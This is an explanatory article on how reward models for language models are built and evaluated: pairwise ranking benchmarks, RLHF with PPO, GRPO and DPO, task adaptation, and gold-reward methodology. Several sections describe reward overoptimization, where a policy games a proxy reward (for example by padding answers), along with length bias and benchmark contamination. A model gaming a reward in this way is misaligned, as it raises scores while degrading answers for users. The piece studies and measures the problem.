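# Evaluating reward models on response ranking, task adaptation and RLHF downstream performance

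## What is a reward model, and in which three settings is it used?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt or picks the better of two responses. Developers use them with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because nobody has a formula for qualities such as helpfulness or clarity. People can compare two answers and choose the one they prefer, and a reward model is meant to predict those choices for answers that no person has seen. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces the approach to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who converted pairwise choices into numerical rewards.

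A reward model has three uses. It can help train a language model through RLHF, or rank existing answers without training the language model. Developers can also retrain a general reward model for a new task, ideally with a small number of new comparisons. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tests a single reward model design in all three settings.

### From a pair of answers to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. For example, an annotator might compare two responses to the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" The pigment answer is "As the days shorten the tree stops making green chlorophyll, and yellow pigments that were in the leaf all summer start to show." The weather answer is "Because it gets colder." If the annotator chooses the pigment answer, it becomes the preferred response and the weather answer becomes the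 rejected one.

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the usual way of collecting such pairs. A language model generates several responses to each prompt, the developers draw two at random, and a human expert picks one by criteria such as clarity, relevance and accuracy. The expert could instead rate each response from one to five, or rank a whole list. Ratings can be inconsistent, although they look more informative than choices. Two experts may score nearly identical responses differently, and a model fitted to those scores learns the inconsistency.

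To get from choices to scores, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952; *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes it as the most common assumption in reward modelling. It supposes that every response has a hidden strength and that the gap between two strengths fixes the odds of one response beating the other. Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the pigment answer, y₂ for the weather answer and r(x, y) for the score of a response. Then

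P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the pigment answer scores 2.0 and the weather answer scores 0.5 (all numbers in this example are invented), the gap of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82.

Training starts from a model whose scores are meaningless and adjusts it until the probabilities fit the annotators' choices. It does this by reducing a loss, which for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. For the scores above, the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, it would be about 1.70, and training would raise the pigment answer's score and lower the weather answer's. The algorithm minimises the average loss over all the pairs.

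The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability, and hence the loss, unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the loss doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to those for another. To compare reward models with one another, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each model's scores so that the untrained policy's answers scored zero on average.

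### Discriminative and generative reward models

A discriminative reward model outputs one number per response. Developers usually make one from an existing language model, which turns a text into a long vector of numbers at each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses the vector at the final position to predict the next token. They replace this prediction step with one that produces a score. In the design that Xiao and Zhu describe, the developer joins the prompt and response into one text and multiplies the vector at the last token by a column of trained weights to get the score. The model is trained on pairs of responses but afterwards scores each response separately, so the pigment answer gets 2.0 whether or not the weather answer is also scored.

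A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. Its input contains the prompt, both responses and an instruction to answer "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. Training raises the probability of the correct letter. Some generative models write an assessment of the two responses before the letter. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) train such a model on the sum of two losses, one for the written rationale and one for the verdict that follows it.

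The two designs are mathematically similar. A language model computes a raw number for each token it might write next. When "A" and "B" are the only candidates, the probability of "A" is the sigmoid of the difference between their raw numbers, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. In GRAM, Wang and colleagues train with label smoothing, which reserves a small share ε of the target probability for the wrong letter. They show that the resulting loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss plus ε times the difference between the two raw numbers, a term that discourages extreme confidence.

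In a discriminative model, each score depends on one response, whereas in a generative model, both raw numbers depend on the two responses together. A generative model therefore doesn't give the pigment answer its own score, only a probability that it beats the specific response it is compared with.

For many purposes a developer needs a number per response anyway, and GRAM supplies one by bringing in a reference response as the rival. Language models that compare two texts often favour one position over the other regardless of content, so the calculation covers both orders:

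score of y = ½ × [ P("A" when y comes first) + P("B" when y comes second) ].

Suppose the weather answer is the reference. With the pigment answer first, the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9; with the pigment answer second, it gives "B" a probability of 0.7. The pigment answer's score is the average, 0.8. Wang, Gan and colleagues call this score a log-probability, but the formula averages plain probabilities, so it always lies between 0 and 1. A different reference could produce a different score for the same answer. They use the score for both ranking and RLHF. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later criticized the use of probability-based scores of this type as a training signal.

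### The three settings

The language model whose responses the reward model judges is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens. The table shows what the reward model has to do in each setting and where the responses come from.

| Setting | What the reward model receives | What it must output | Who produces the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
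| Response ranking | A prompt and two or more finished responses | An order, or the best response | Any language model or person; the set is fixed before ranking begins |
| Use in RLHF | A prompt and a newly sampled response, plus a reference response if the reward model is generative | A number for every response | The policy in training, whose responses change as it learns |
| Task adaptation | Preference pairs from the new task, then new prompts and responses from it | Judgements that match the preferences of the new task | The models or people behind the task's data; later, whichever policy the adapted model serves |

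#### Response ranking

Ranking two responses means choosing the better one. GRAM scores each response using the other as the reference. In the example, the pigment answer gets 0.8 and the weather answer 0.2. For a longer list, Wang and colleagues pick one response at random as the reference for all the others and give it a fixed score of 0.5, because a response ties with itself. To find only the best response, they can skip the scores and compare the first response with the second, keep the better one, compare that with the third, and so on through the list.

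The main practical use of ranking is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If N = 2 and the policy generates the two leaf answers, the user receives the pigment answer. Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's parameters.

#### Use in RLHF

In RLHF, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This requires a numerical score for each individual response, which a discriminative reward model outputs directly. For a generative reward model, Wang and colleagues compare each sampled response with the policy's "greedy" response, which the policy produces by choosing the most probable token at every step. The reward measures how likely the sampled response is to be better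 than the greedy one.

The classic training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It compares the reward a response earned with the expected reward, and the difference, called the advantage, determines whether the response's tokens become more or less probable. The expected reward comes from a value model, a separate network that learns during training to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. PPO also limits each update by capping the credit it gives for changing a token's probability beyond a narrow range. RLHF versions add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the original policy, called the reference model. Xiao and Zhu therefore count four networks: the policy, the reward model, the value model and the reference model.

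Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does away with the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, introduced it partly because a value model can be as large as the policy, and partly because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all and computes

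advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the policy produces the pigment answer, the weather answer and a third answer that mentions chlorophyll more briefly, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 0.5 and 1.9. The mean is 1.47 and the standard deviation 0.68, so the advantages are about 0.78 for the pigment answer, −1.41 for the weather answer and 0.63 for the brief one. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The penalty for drifting goes directly into the loss, whereas PPO for language models commonly subtracts it from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that for questions with right and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all the responses in a group are right, or nearly all wrong, because the standard deviation is then small.

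Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It starts from the same goal as PPO, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Xiao and Zhu show that the best possible policy for that goal has an exact formula: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the formula expresses the reward through the policy. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this last term cancels when one subtracts one score from another. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, that leaves the loss that *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also writes out:

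loss = −log σ( β × [ log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response ] ).

Training on the leaf pair raises the probability of the pigment answer relative to the weather answer, measured against the reference model. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and needs no sampling during training. It involves a separate reward model only if someone used one to label the pairs beforehand.

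#### Task adaptation

The last setting, task adaptation, changes the reward model itself. Preferences depend on the task, and developers with a specialized task can rarely afford a full-size set of human comparisons. Suppose the task is to write for four-year-olds, and the annotators now choose "Because it gets colder." A general reward model puts this pair in the wrong order. After fine-tuning (further training) on pairs from the new task, it should order this pair correctly, along with pairs for prompts outside the fine-tuning data. The fewer pairs this takes, the more useful the general model is as a starting point, which is why Wang and colleagues describe GRAM as a foundation reward model. The adapted model is then usually used for ranking or in RLHF.

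### Proxy and gold reward

A reward model only approximates what people want, so researchers distinguish the proxy reward, the score an algorithm optimises, from the gold reward, a separate score that stands in for true quality. Human judgement would be the natural gold standard, but collecting enough of it for such studies is too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller proxy models on its labels.

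Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. For example, a proxy may learn from many pairs like the leaf pair that longer answers with technical words tend to win. Early in training this does little harm, because the policy moves from curt answers to informative ones. Later the policy pads every answer with plant chemistry, and its scores keep rising while the answers become less useful to readers. Gao and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

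Researchers who plot such a decline usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For each response the optimised policy generates, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the original, then average over many responses. The result is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that used to be rare. The drift penalties in PPO and GRPO apply to this quantity. Best-of-N changes no parameters, but choosing the top response still changes which responses come out, and researchers compute its divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N. That is 0.19 for N = 2 and about 3.6 for N = 100, so a large increase in sampling raises the divergence only modestly.

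### Different demands on the same model

Ranking uses only the order of the scores, so doubling or compressing them all would not change which response ranks first. Reinforcement learning uses the scores' actual values. In RRC, Wang and colleagues say that a reward for this purpose should put responses to the same prompt in the right order, with gaps between scores proportional to the gaps in quality.

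The first reward model scored the three leaf answers 2.0 (pigment), 1.9 (brief) and 0.5 (weather). A second reward model might score them 2.0, 0.6 and 0.5. Both models rank the answers in the same order, so no ranking test on these answers could distinguish them. Under GRPO, however, the brief answer has an advantage of 0.63 with the first model and −0.63 with the second, so the policy learns to give that answer more often with the first model and less often with the second.

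In RLHF, the policy's responses also drift away from the kind that annotators judged, so a reward model that ranked the old responses correctly may rank the new ones incorrectly. Adaptation depends on how far a small set of new pairs can shift the model's scores, which accuracy before fine-tuning does not measure. A reward model that does well in one setting may therefore do badly in another. Finding out how often this happens requires testing the same reward models in more than one setting.

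## How is response ranking tested?

Testing response ranking takes little compute because it doesn't require training a policy. A tester collects prompts with finished responses, labels the better ones, scores all the responses with the reward model and counts how often the scores agree with the labels. Tests differ in how many responses the reward model compares and in where the labels come from.

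### Pairwise accuracy

The simplest test item is a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with one labelled as better. A reward model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores that response higher. Random scoring would average 50%.

Pairwise accuracy treats all misordered pairs alike. Suppose the true order of five responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. A reward model that swaps only A and B and another that swaps only D and E each get nine of the ten pairs right, so both have an accuracy of 90%. In best-of-five sampling, however, the first model picks B instead of A, while the second still picks A. Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores.

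In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for reward models. It uses this format and has 2,985 prompts in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The *RewardBench* paper describes pairs with subtle but verifiable differences, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), many of the pairs come from older chatbot evaluations and have hand-checked labels. Others pair working code with buggy code, or test whether a refusal was appropriate.

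RM-Bench, also from 2024, draws on the same pool of prompts but varies the style and length of the responses (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) breaks down RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts. For 529 mathematics and 228 programming prompts, known answers and unit tests determine which response is correct. For 129 chat prompts, the language model GPT-4o wrote the preferred response, and the benchmark's makers inserted factual errors into it to create the rejected one. Another 284 prompts are harmful and call for a refusal. The other 157, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, only look alarming and call for a proper answer.

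JudgeBench pairs a correct response with a plausible but incorrect one in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same language model writes both responses (*FastGuide*, 2026), so a reward model cannot succeed merely by recognising a stronger model's writing.

Frick and colleagues built their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from two data sets. One contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and picks the better answer. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models and more than 121 languages, with English making up about 55%. Accuracy is the share of votes that the reward model predicts correctly, excluding ties. Frick and colleagues also rank the 20 language models by the reward model's choices and compare that order with the one the votes produce. A reward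 model may predict individual votes poorly and still get this order right if its errors cancel out.

### One right answer among four

In RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the best of four responses. Only one of the four is correct in five of the six domains. Random guessing scores 25%, so the gap between chance and a good reward model can be wider than on a pairwise test, where guessing scores 50%.

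To pick the correct response, the model has to score it above all three others. Errors in these comparisons are correlated because all three involve the correct response, and a model that underrates it tends to lose several of them together. If errors were independent, a model that wins 80% of such comparisons would pick the correct response in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of cases, or about 51%. If scoring errors instead follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every response, 80% pairwise accuracy corresponds to a success rate of about 61%. With random scores, multiplying 0.5 three times gives 12.5%, but the true success rate is 25%.

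A best-of-four test always catches the swap of A and B from the earlier example, but it cannot detect mistakes in the order of the three incorrect responses. Such mistakes hardly matter for best-of-N sampling, but they can matter in RLHF, where every sampled response's score affects training.

Malik and colleagues test generative models in two ways. They either show the model all four responses and ask it to pick the best, or ask it to rate each response separately from 1 to 10. They report the higher score. Separate ratings often produce ties, and a model that gives its top rating to the correct response and one other gets half a point.

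The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. The responses come mostly from 20 language models.

| Domain | Prompts | What the correct response does | How Malik and colleagues made the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | GPT-4o judged accuracy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to identify the same best response |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the constraint, and people checked that obeying it had not spoiled the answer |
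| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Language models voted on the answer, and people checked every item |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses appropriately | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The rejected responses answer altered versions of the prompt; people checked the method but not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several valid answers | People wrote the items with AI help and checked them |

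In the instruction-following domain, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a strong answer that broke the prompt's constraint might be compared with a poor one that obeyed it, and it would be unclear which should rank higher.

Ties is the only domain that tests the size of score differences as well as their order. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", "red" and "green" are both right and "brown" is wrong. The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must exceed the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. A model that gives red 3.0, green 2.8 and brown 1.0 meets both conditions. A model that gives red 5.0, green 2.0 and brown 1.5 meets only the first, because it separates red from green far more than green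 from brown. In RLHF, scores like these would push a policy towards always answering "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

The overall result is the plain average of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

### Best-of-K curves

PPE's other data set tests what happens as the reward model chooses from more and more responses. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five benchmarks whose answers a program can check: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for science, MBPP-Plus for programming and IFEval for instruction following. Four language models answered the prompts, with 32 sampled responses per prompt. The final set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses, each marked right or wrong.

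A best-of-K curve shows how often the response with the highest reward score is right among K responses drawn at random from the 32. For each K from 1 to 32, the tester repeats the draw many times and plots the fraction of top-scoring responses that are right.

Suppose 8 of the 32 responses to a prompt are correct. A reward model with random scores picks a correct one 25% of the time at every K, so its curve is flat. A perfect reward model succeeds whenever at least one of the K sampled responses is correct, which happens about 70% of the time at K = 4 and always at K = 32. The random baseline depends on how often the policy answers correctly, whereas in the other formats it is fixed at 50% or 25%.

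Frick and colleagues removed prompts for which all 32 responses were right or all were wrong, since the choice of reward model could not affect the result. They also removed most prompts with under 10% or over 90% right responses, partly because a rare right answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning.

Frick and colleagues summarise each curve by its highest point, its value at K = 32 and its average squared distance from the perfect curve. A curve that rises and then falls indicates overoptimization. A larger sample of responses is more likely to contain both a right answer and a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. Many reward models showed this decline on the programming problems. By the best-of-N formula, K = 32 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.5, which they consider similar to the shift that PPO produces.

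*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a reward model that samples many possible scores for a response and averages them. Across the five benchmarks, the response it selected was right 51.2% of the time when choosing from K = 2 responses, 57.4% at K = 16 and 57.6% at K = 32. Doubling K from 16 to 32 therefore added only 0.2 percentage points, although a perfect model would reach 100% at K = 32 because the filtering leaves at least one right response in every set of 32.

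The curves measure only correctness, so they can't show whether a reward model prefers a confusing correct answer to a clear one. The test also keeps the policy fixed, so it includes none of the unusual responses that a policy may learn to write during RLHF.

Because a generative judge cannot easily compare 32 responses at once, Frick and colleagues added a pairwise version with five pairs per prompt, each containing one correct and one incorrect response. The best reward model in their 2024 comparison, Athene-RM-70B, got 69% of these pairs right on average. No model exceeded 63% on GPQA.

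### Current scores and weak areas

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reports a RewardBench 2 score of 85.0 for its own system, in which a general language model, Qwen3.5-27B, uses rubrics and checking tools before giving a verdict. Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1 without the rubrics and tools, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a discriminative reward model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for *RewardBench 2* covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

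Progress since the original RewardBench has been substantial. Starling-RM-34B was among the top five models when that leaderboard opened in 2024. It scores 45.5 on RewardBench 2 in a September 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues.

Averages in the eighties hide large differences between domains, as a selection from the results of Malik and colleagues shows.

| Model | Average | Precise instruction following | Math | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Ties |
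|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

Reward models score lowest on precise instruction following, where only three of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list exceed 55%. Small differences between these scores mean little, because with 160 prompts a score near 66% has a standard error of almost four percentage points.

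Chen and colleagues found the same weakness on IF-RewardBench, a separate test of how well models rank responses by how closely they follow instructions. It uses Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2's instruction-following column scored 0.13, which means it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. Three other discriminative models scored between 0.05 and 0.12, while the general language model Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.51 and Skill-RM 0.52. The ability to write a verdict does not solve the problem by itself, since fine-tuned generative models scored 0.05 and 0.07, no better than the discriminative ones.

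General language models score highest in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.2, against 77.6 for the best specialised reward model in the list. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several language models and found that the starting model mattered more for mathematics than the preference data. Their best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6 and beat those built on Llama and Tulu models ten times as large. The closed models in these results date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

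A good score on one test set doesn't guarantee a good score on another. In the September 2026 comparison, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward both score 76.7 on RewardBench 2. On PPE's human votes, the Nemotron model scores 64.2 and QRM scores 52.3, barely above guessing. On PPE's correctness data, the Nemotron model scores 63.2 and QRM scores 54.8.

### Contamination and style bias

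A reward model's test score is inflated if its training data contained the test items. The maintainers of the original RewardBench have frozen its leaderboard, warning that developers of many top models had unintentionally trained them on contaminated, AI-generated data. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because the new questions are harder. But scores on the two versions also agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. They took this as a sign that the other developers had tuned their models to the older test.

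Contamination can also affect how well a benchmark predicts downstream performance. PPE's correctness data reuse prompts from public benchmarks that developers also use to evaluate finished policies. A reward model trained on those prompts may appear to do well in both evaluations even if it isn't good at judging responses to new prompts. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty common evaluations and found no overlap. This protection lasts only as long as developers keep the published prompts out of their training data. Another remedy is to collect new human votes, which Frick and colleagues can do at any time through Chatbot Arena.

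Even without contamination, a reward model may score well by relying on features other than quality, such as length. In the easiest chat pairs of the original RewardBench, the preferred text averages 2,283 characters, prompt included, and the rejected text 646. Always choosing the longer response would get most of these pairs right. In the pairs about dangerous requests, the preferred text is shorter because refusals are short.

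Frick and colleagues checked for this shortcut by including a baseline in their correctness test, NaiveVerbosityModel, which prefers the more verbose response. It scored 46% on average and only 31% on programming, so the correct program was usually the less verbose one. Two trained reward models, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, also scored below 50% on the programming pairs (44% and 49%). A bias towards long answers would explain this, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

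How a benchmark's wrong answers are made also matters. Frick and colleagues object to deliberately inserted errors because these may differ from the errors language models make unprompted. Malik and colleagues found support for this concern when they built their Factuality domain, as reward models had more trouble with natural errors than with errors a language model had been told to make. Malik and colleagues still used both kinds because natural errors alone would have yielded too few items. RM-Bench's chat pairs rely entirely on inserted errors, so they may make reward models look more capable than they are.

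Reward models also favour text from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues compared rankings of responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that this preference was slight but statistically significant. A test with responses from only one source would give an advantage to reward models related to it, which is one reason RewardBench 2 uses responses from many models.

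### Human votes or verified answers?

Researchers disagree about what the labels should represent. Some favor human votes because RLHF is supposed to produce answers people prefer, and votes measure this preference directly on questions people actually ask. Votes also cover qualities no program can check, such as tone or whether an answer suits a four-year-old.

Malik and colleagues chose correctness as the standard for RewardBench 2 because preferences are subjective, and a benchmark based on them turns one group's tastes into a target for everyone. In MultiPref, a data set in which several people judge each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 45.6% of cases. But agreement depends on the question, and for harmlessness the annotators fully agreed on 87.1% of the examples.

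Disagreement also limits how accurately any model can predict single votes. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for a well-known set of human comparisons from Anthropic. Suppose each annotator picks the majority's choice with the same probability p on every pair. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 63% agreement implies that p is about 75%. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would then score about 75%. The best model in Wang and colleagues' comparison scores 70.6% on PPE's votes. If Chatbot Arena users disagree as much as Anthropic's annotators did, that is close to the maximum, whereas the same score on verified answers would leave plenty of room for improvement.

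Verified answers don't have this limit, but they cover less. Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. This is plausible for a mathematics problem, but less so for an instruction such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Malik and colleagues removed that constraint from their data because obeying it made the answers much worse. Some labels in RewardBench 2 are also unproven. Malik and colleagues used two language models to label factuality and a rubric to determine which requests should be refused. To limit disputes, they left out contested safety categories, such as requests for opinions on subjective matters.

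The choice of label can change which reward model looks best. Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on PPE's correctness data and 0.89 with scores on PPE's human votes. Three deliberately bad models, trained on reversed preferences, raised both correlations. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.81 with the correctness data and only 0.46 with the human votes. Noise accounts for part of the decline on the votes, because the remaining 14 models lie within four points of one another there. Still, a developer choosing among competent reward models could easily pick a different one depending on whether the labels came from voters or from an answer key.

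## How is a reward model's performance in RLHF tested?

Researchers test a reward model in RLHF by training a policy against it and measuring how good the policy becomes. The result also depends on the starting policy, the prompts, and the training algorithm and its settings, so a fair comparison changes only the reward model.

### The procedure

The starting policy is usually a language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers. The tester trains a separate copy of this policy with each reward model, then has every trained policy answer the same new prompts. The starting policy answers them too, so the tester can check whether the training helped.

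Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open policy with 8 billion parameters, and drew prompts from the same set. Because mixing tokenizers complicates the training code, they used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, which excluded those built on Qwen or Gemma.

For GRAM, Wang and colleagues did the SFT themselves instead of starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through SFT and RLHF. Its developer has not disclosed the details of that training, and the team's data might have conflicted with it. They updated only the value model during the first 30 steps of PPO, because a value model that predicts badly at the start can damage the policy.

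Testing with DPO instead of PPO takes less compute. Frick and colleagues had each reward model score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then built one preference pair per prompt from the top-scoring response and another chosen at random. Because all the scoring happens before training, this method cannot test how a reward model scores the new kinds of responses that a policy learns to produce during PPO.

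### Gold reward models

Gao and colleagues introduced a method for judging the trained policies that needs no new human labels. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier OpenAI project and treated its scores as the ground truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, and recorded the gold score throughout.

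The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and R for the gold score, with the original policy's average set to zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − β d)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the early gains and β controls how strongly overoptimization counteracts them. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The RL formula probably fails very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

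Gao and colleagues trace the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. The gold score then rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score, because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for high noise. It would still keep rising, so this kind of noise cannot explain a decline. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" stops holding.

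Larger proxies had a lower β, so the policy could move further before quality fell, while α for RL stayed about the same. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with equal loss on the validation pairs withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If that held generally, a test on fixed pairs would provide much of the same information as an RLHF run with less compute.

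A gold reward model can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At N = 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which had a higher gold score of 0.55.

The gold model may also share the errors of the reward models under test, so that a policy that exploits those errors appears to have improved. In GRAM, Wang and colleagues built their gold model on the same Llama model as their 8B reward models but trained it on different preference data. In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found a related bias, in which their reward model gave higher scores to a policy that shared its parameters than to another policy of similar quality.

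### Best-of-N as a cheap stand-in

Best-of-N needs no training, so testers often use it to estimate what RL would do. The usual argument for this rests on KL divergence, which for best-of-N depends only on N. Take any response and let u be the share of the policy's responses that score lower. Choosing the best of N makes that response N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The logarithm of this factor is log N + (N − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/N over the selected responses. Hence, if no responses tie,

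KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | log N | (N − 1)/N | KL | Largest N used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.8 | Malik and colleagues |
| 32 | 3.47 | 0.97 | 2.5 | Frick and colleagues |
| 244 | 5.50 | 1.00 | 4.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | Gao and colleagues |

The formula does not depend on the reward model. Sorting 32 responses alphabetically and keeping the first would also give a divergence of 2.5.

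Frick and colleagues used KL divergence to liken best-of-32 to PPO. But Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain in gold score, and they advise against comparing the two methods by KL divergence. Policy changes unrelated to the reward can raise the divergence too. RL can also reach much higher divergences than best-of-N, which would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to match an RL run that reached 25.

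In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL and best-of-N gave more similar gold scores when compared at the same proxy score, although RL's gold score was lower at first and later peaked higher. Best-of-N is therefore a reasonable test of how well a reward model selects among responses the original policy already gives. It provides little information about how the reward model scores responses the original policy would almost never produce, which RL can make common.

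### AI judges

A general language model can also judge the trained policies. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares each of the policy's answers with a baseline model's answer to the same prompt, and the policy's score is its win rate. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as both judge and baseline, so their policy won only 4.56% of comparisons after SFT, before any PPO.

AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour longer answers, so a reward model can look good merely by teaching the policy to write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which AlpacaEval 2 uses. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the correction fits a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the prompt, the policy and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length difference set to zero. The correction raised the rank correlation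 between the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena leaderboards from 0.93 to 0.98.

Length-controlled win rates correct only partly for answer length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the answer length requested in the prompt. A reward model could therefore raise a policy's win rate by a few points just by moving its answers towards the length that scores best.

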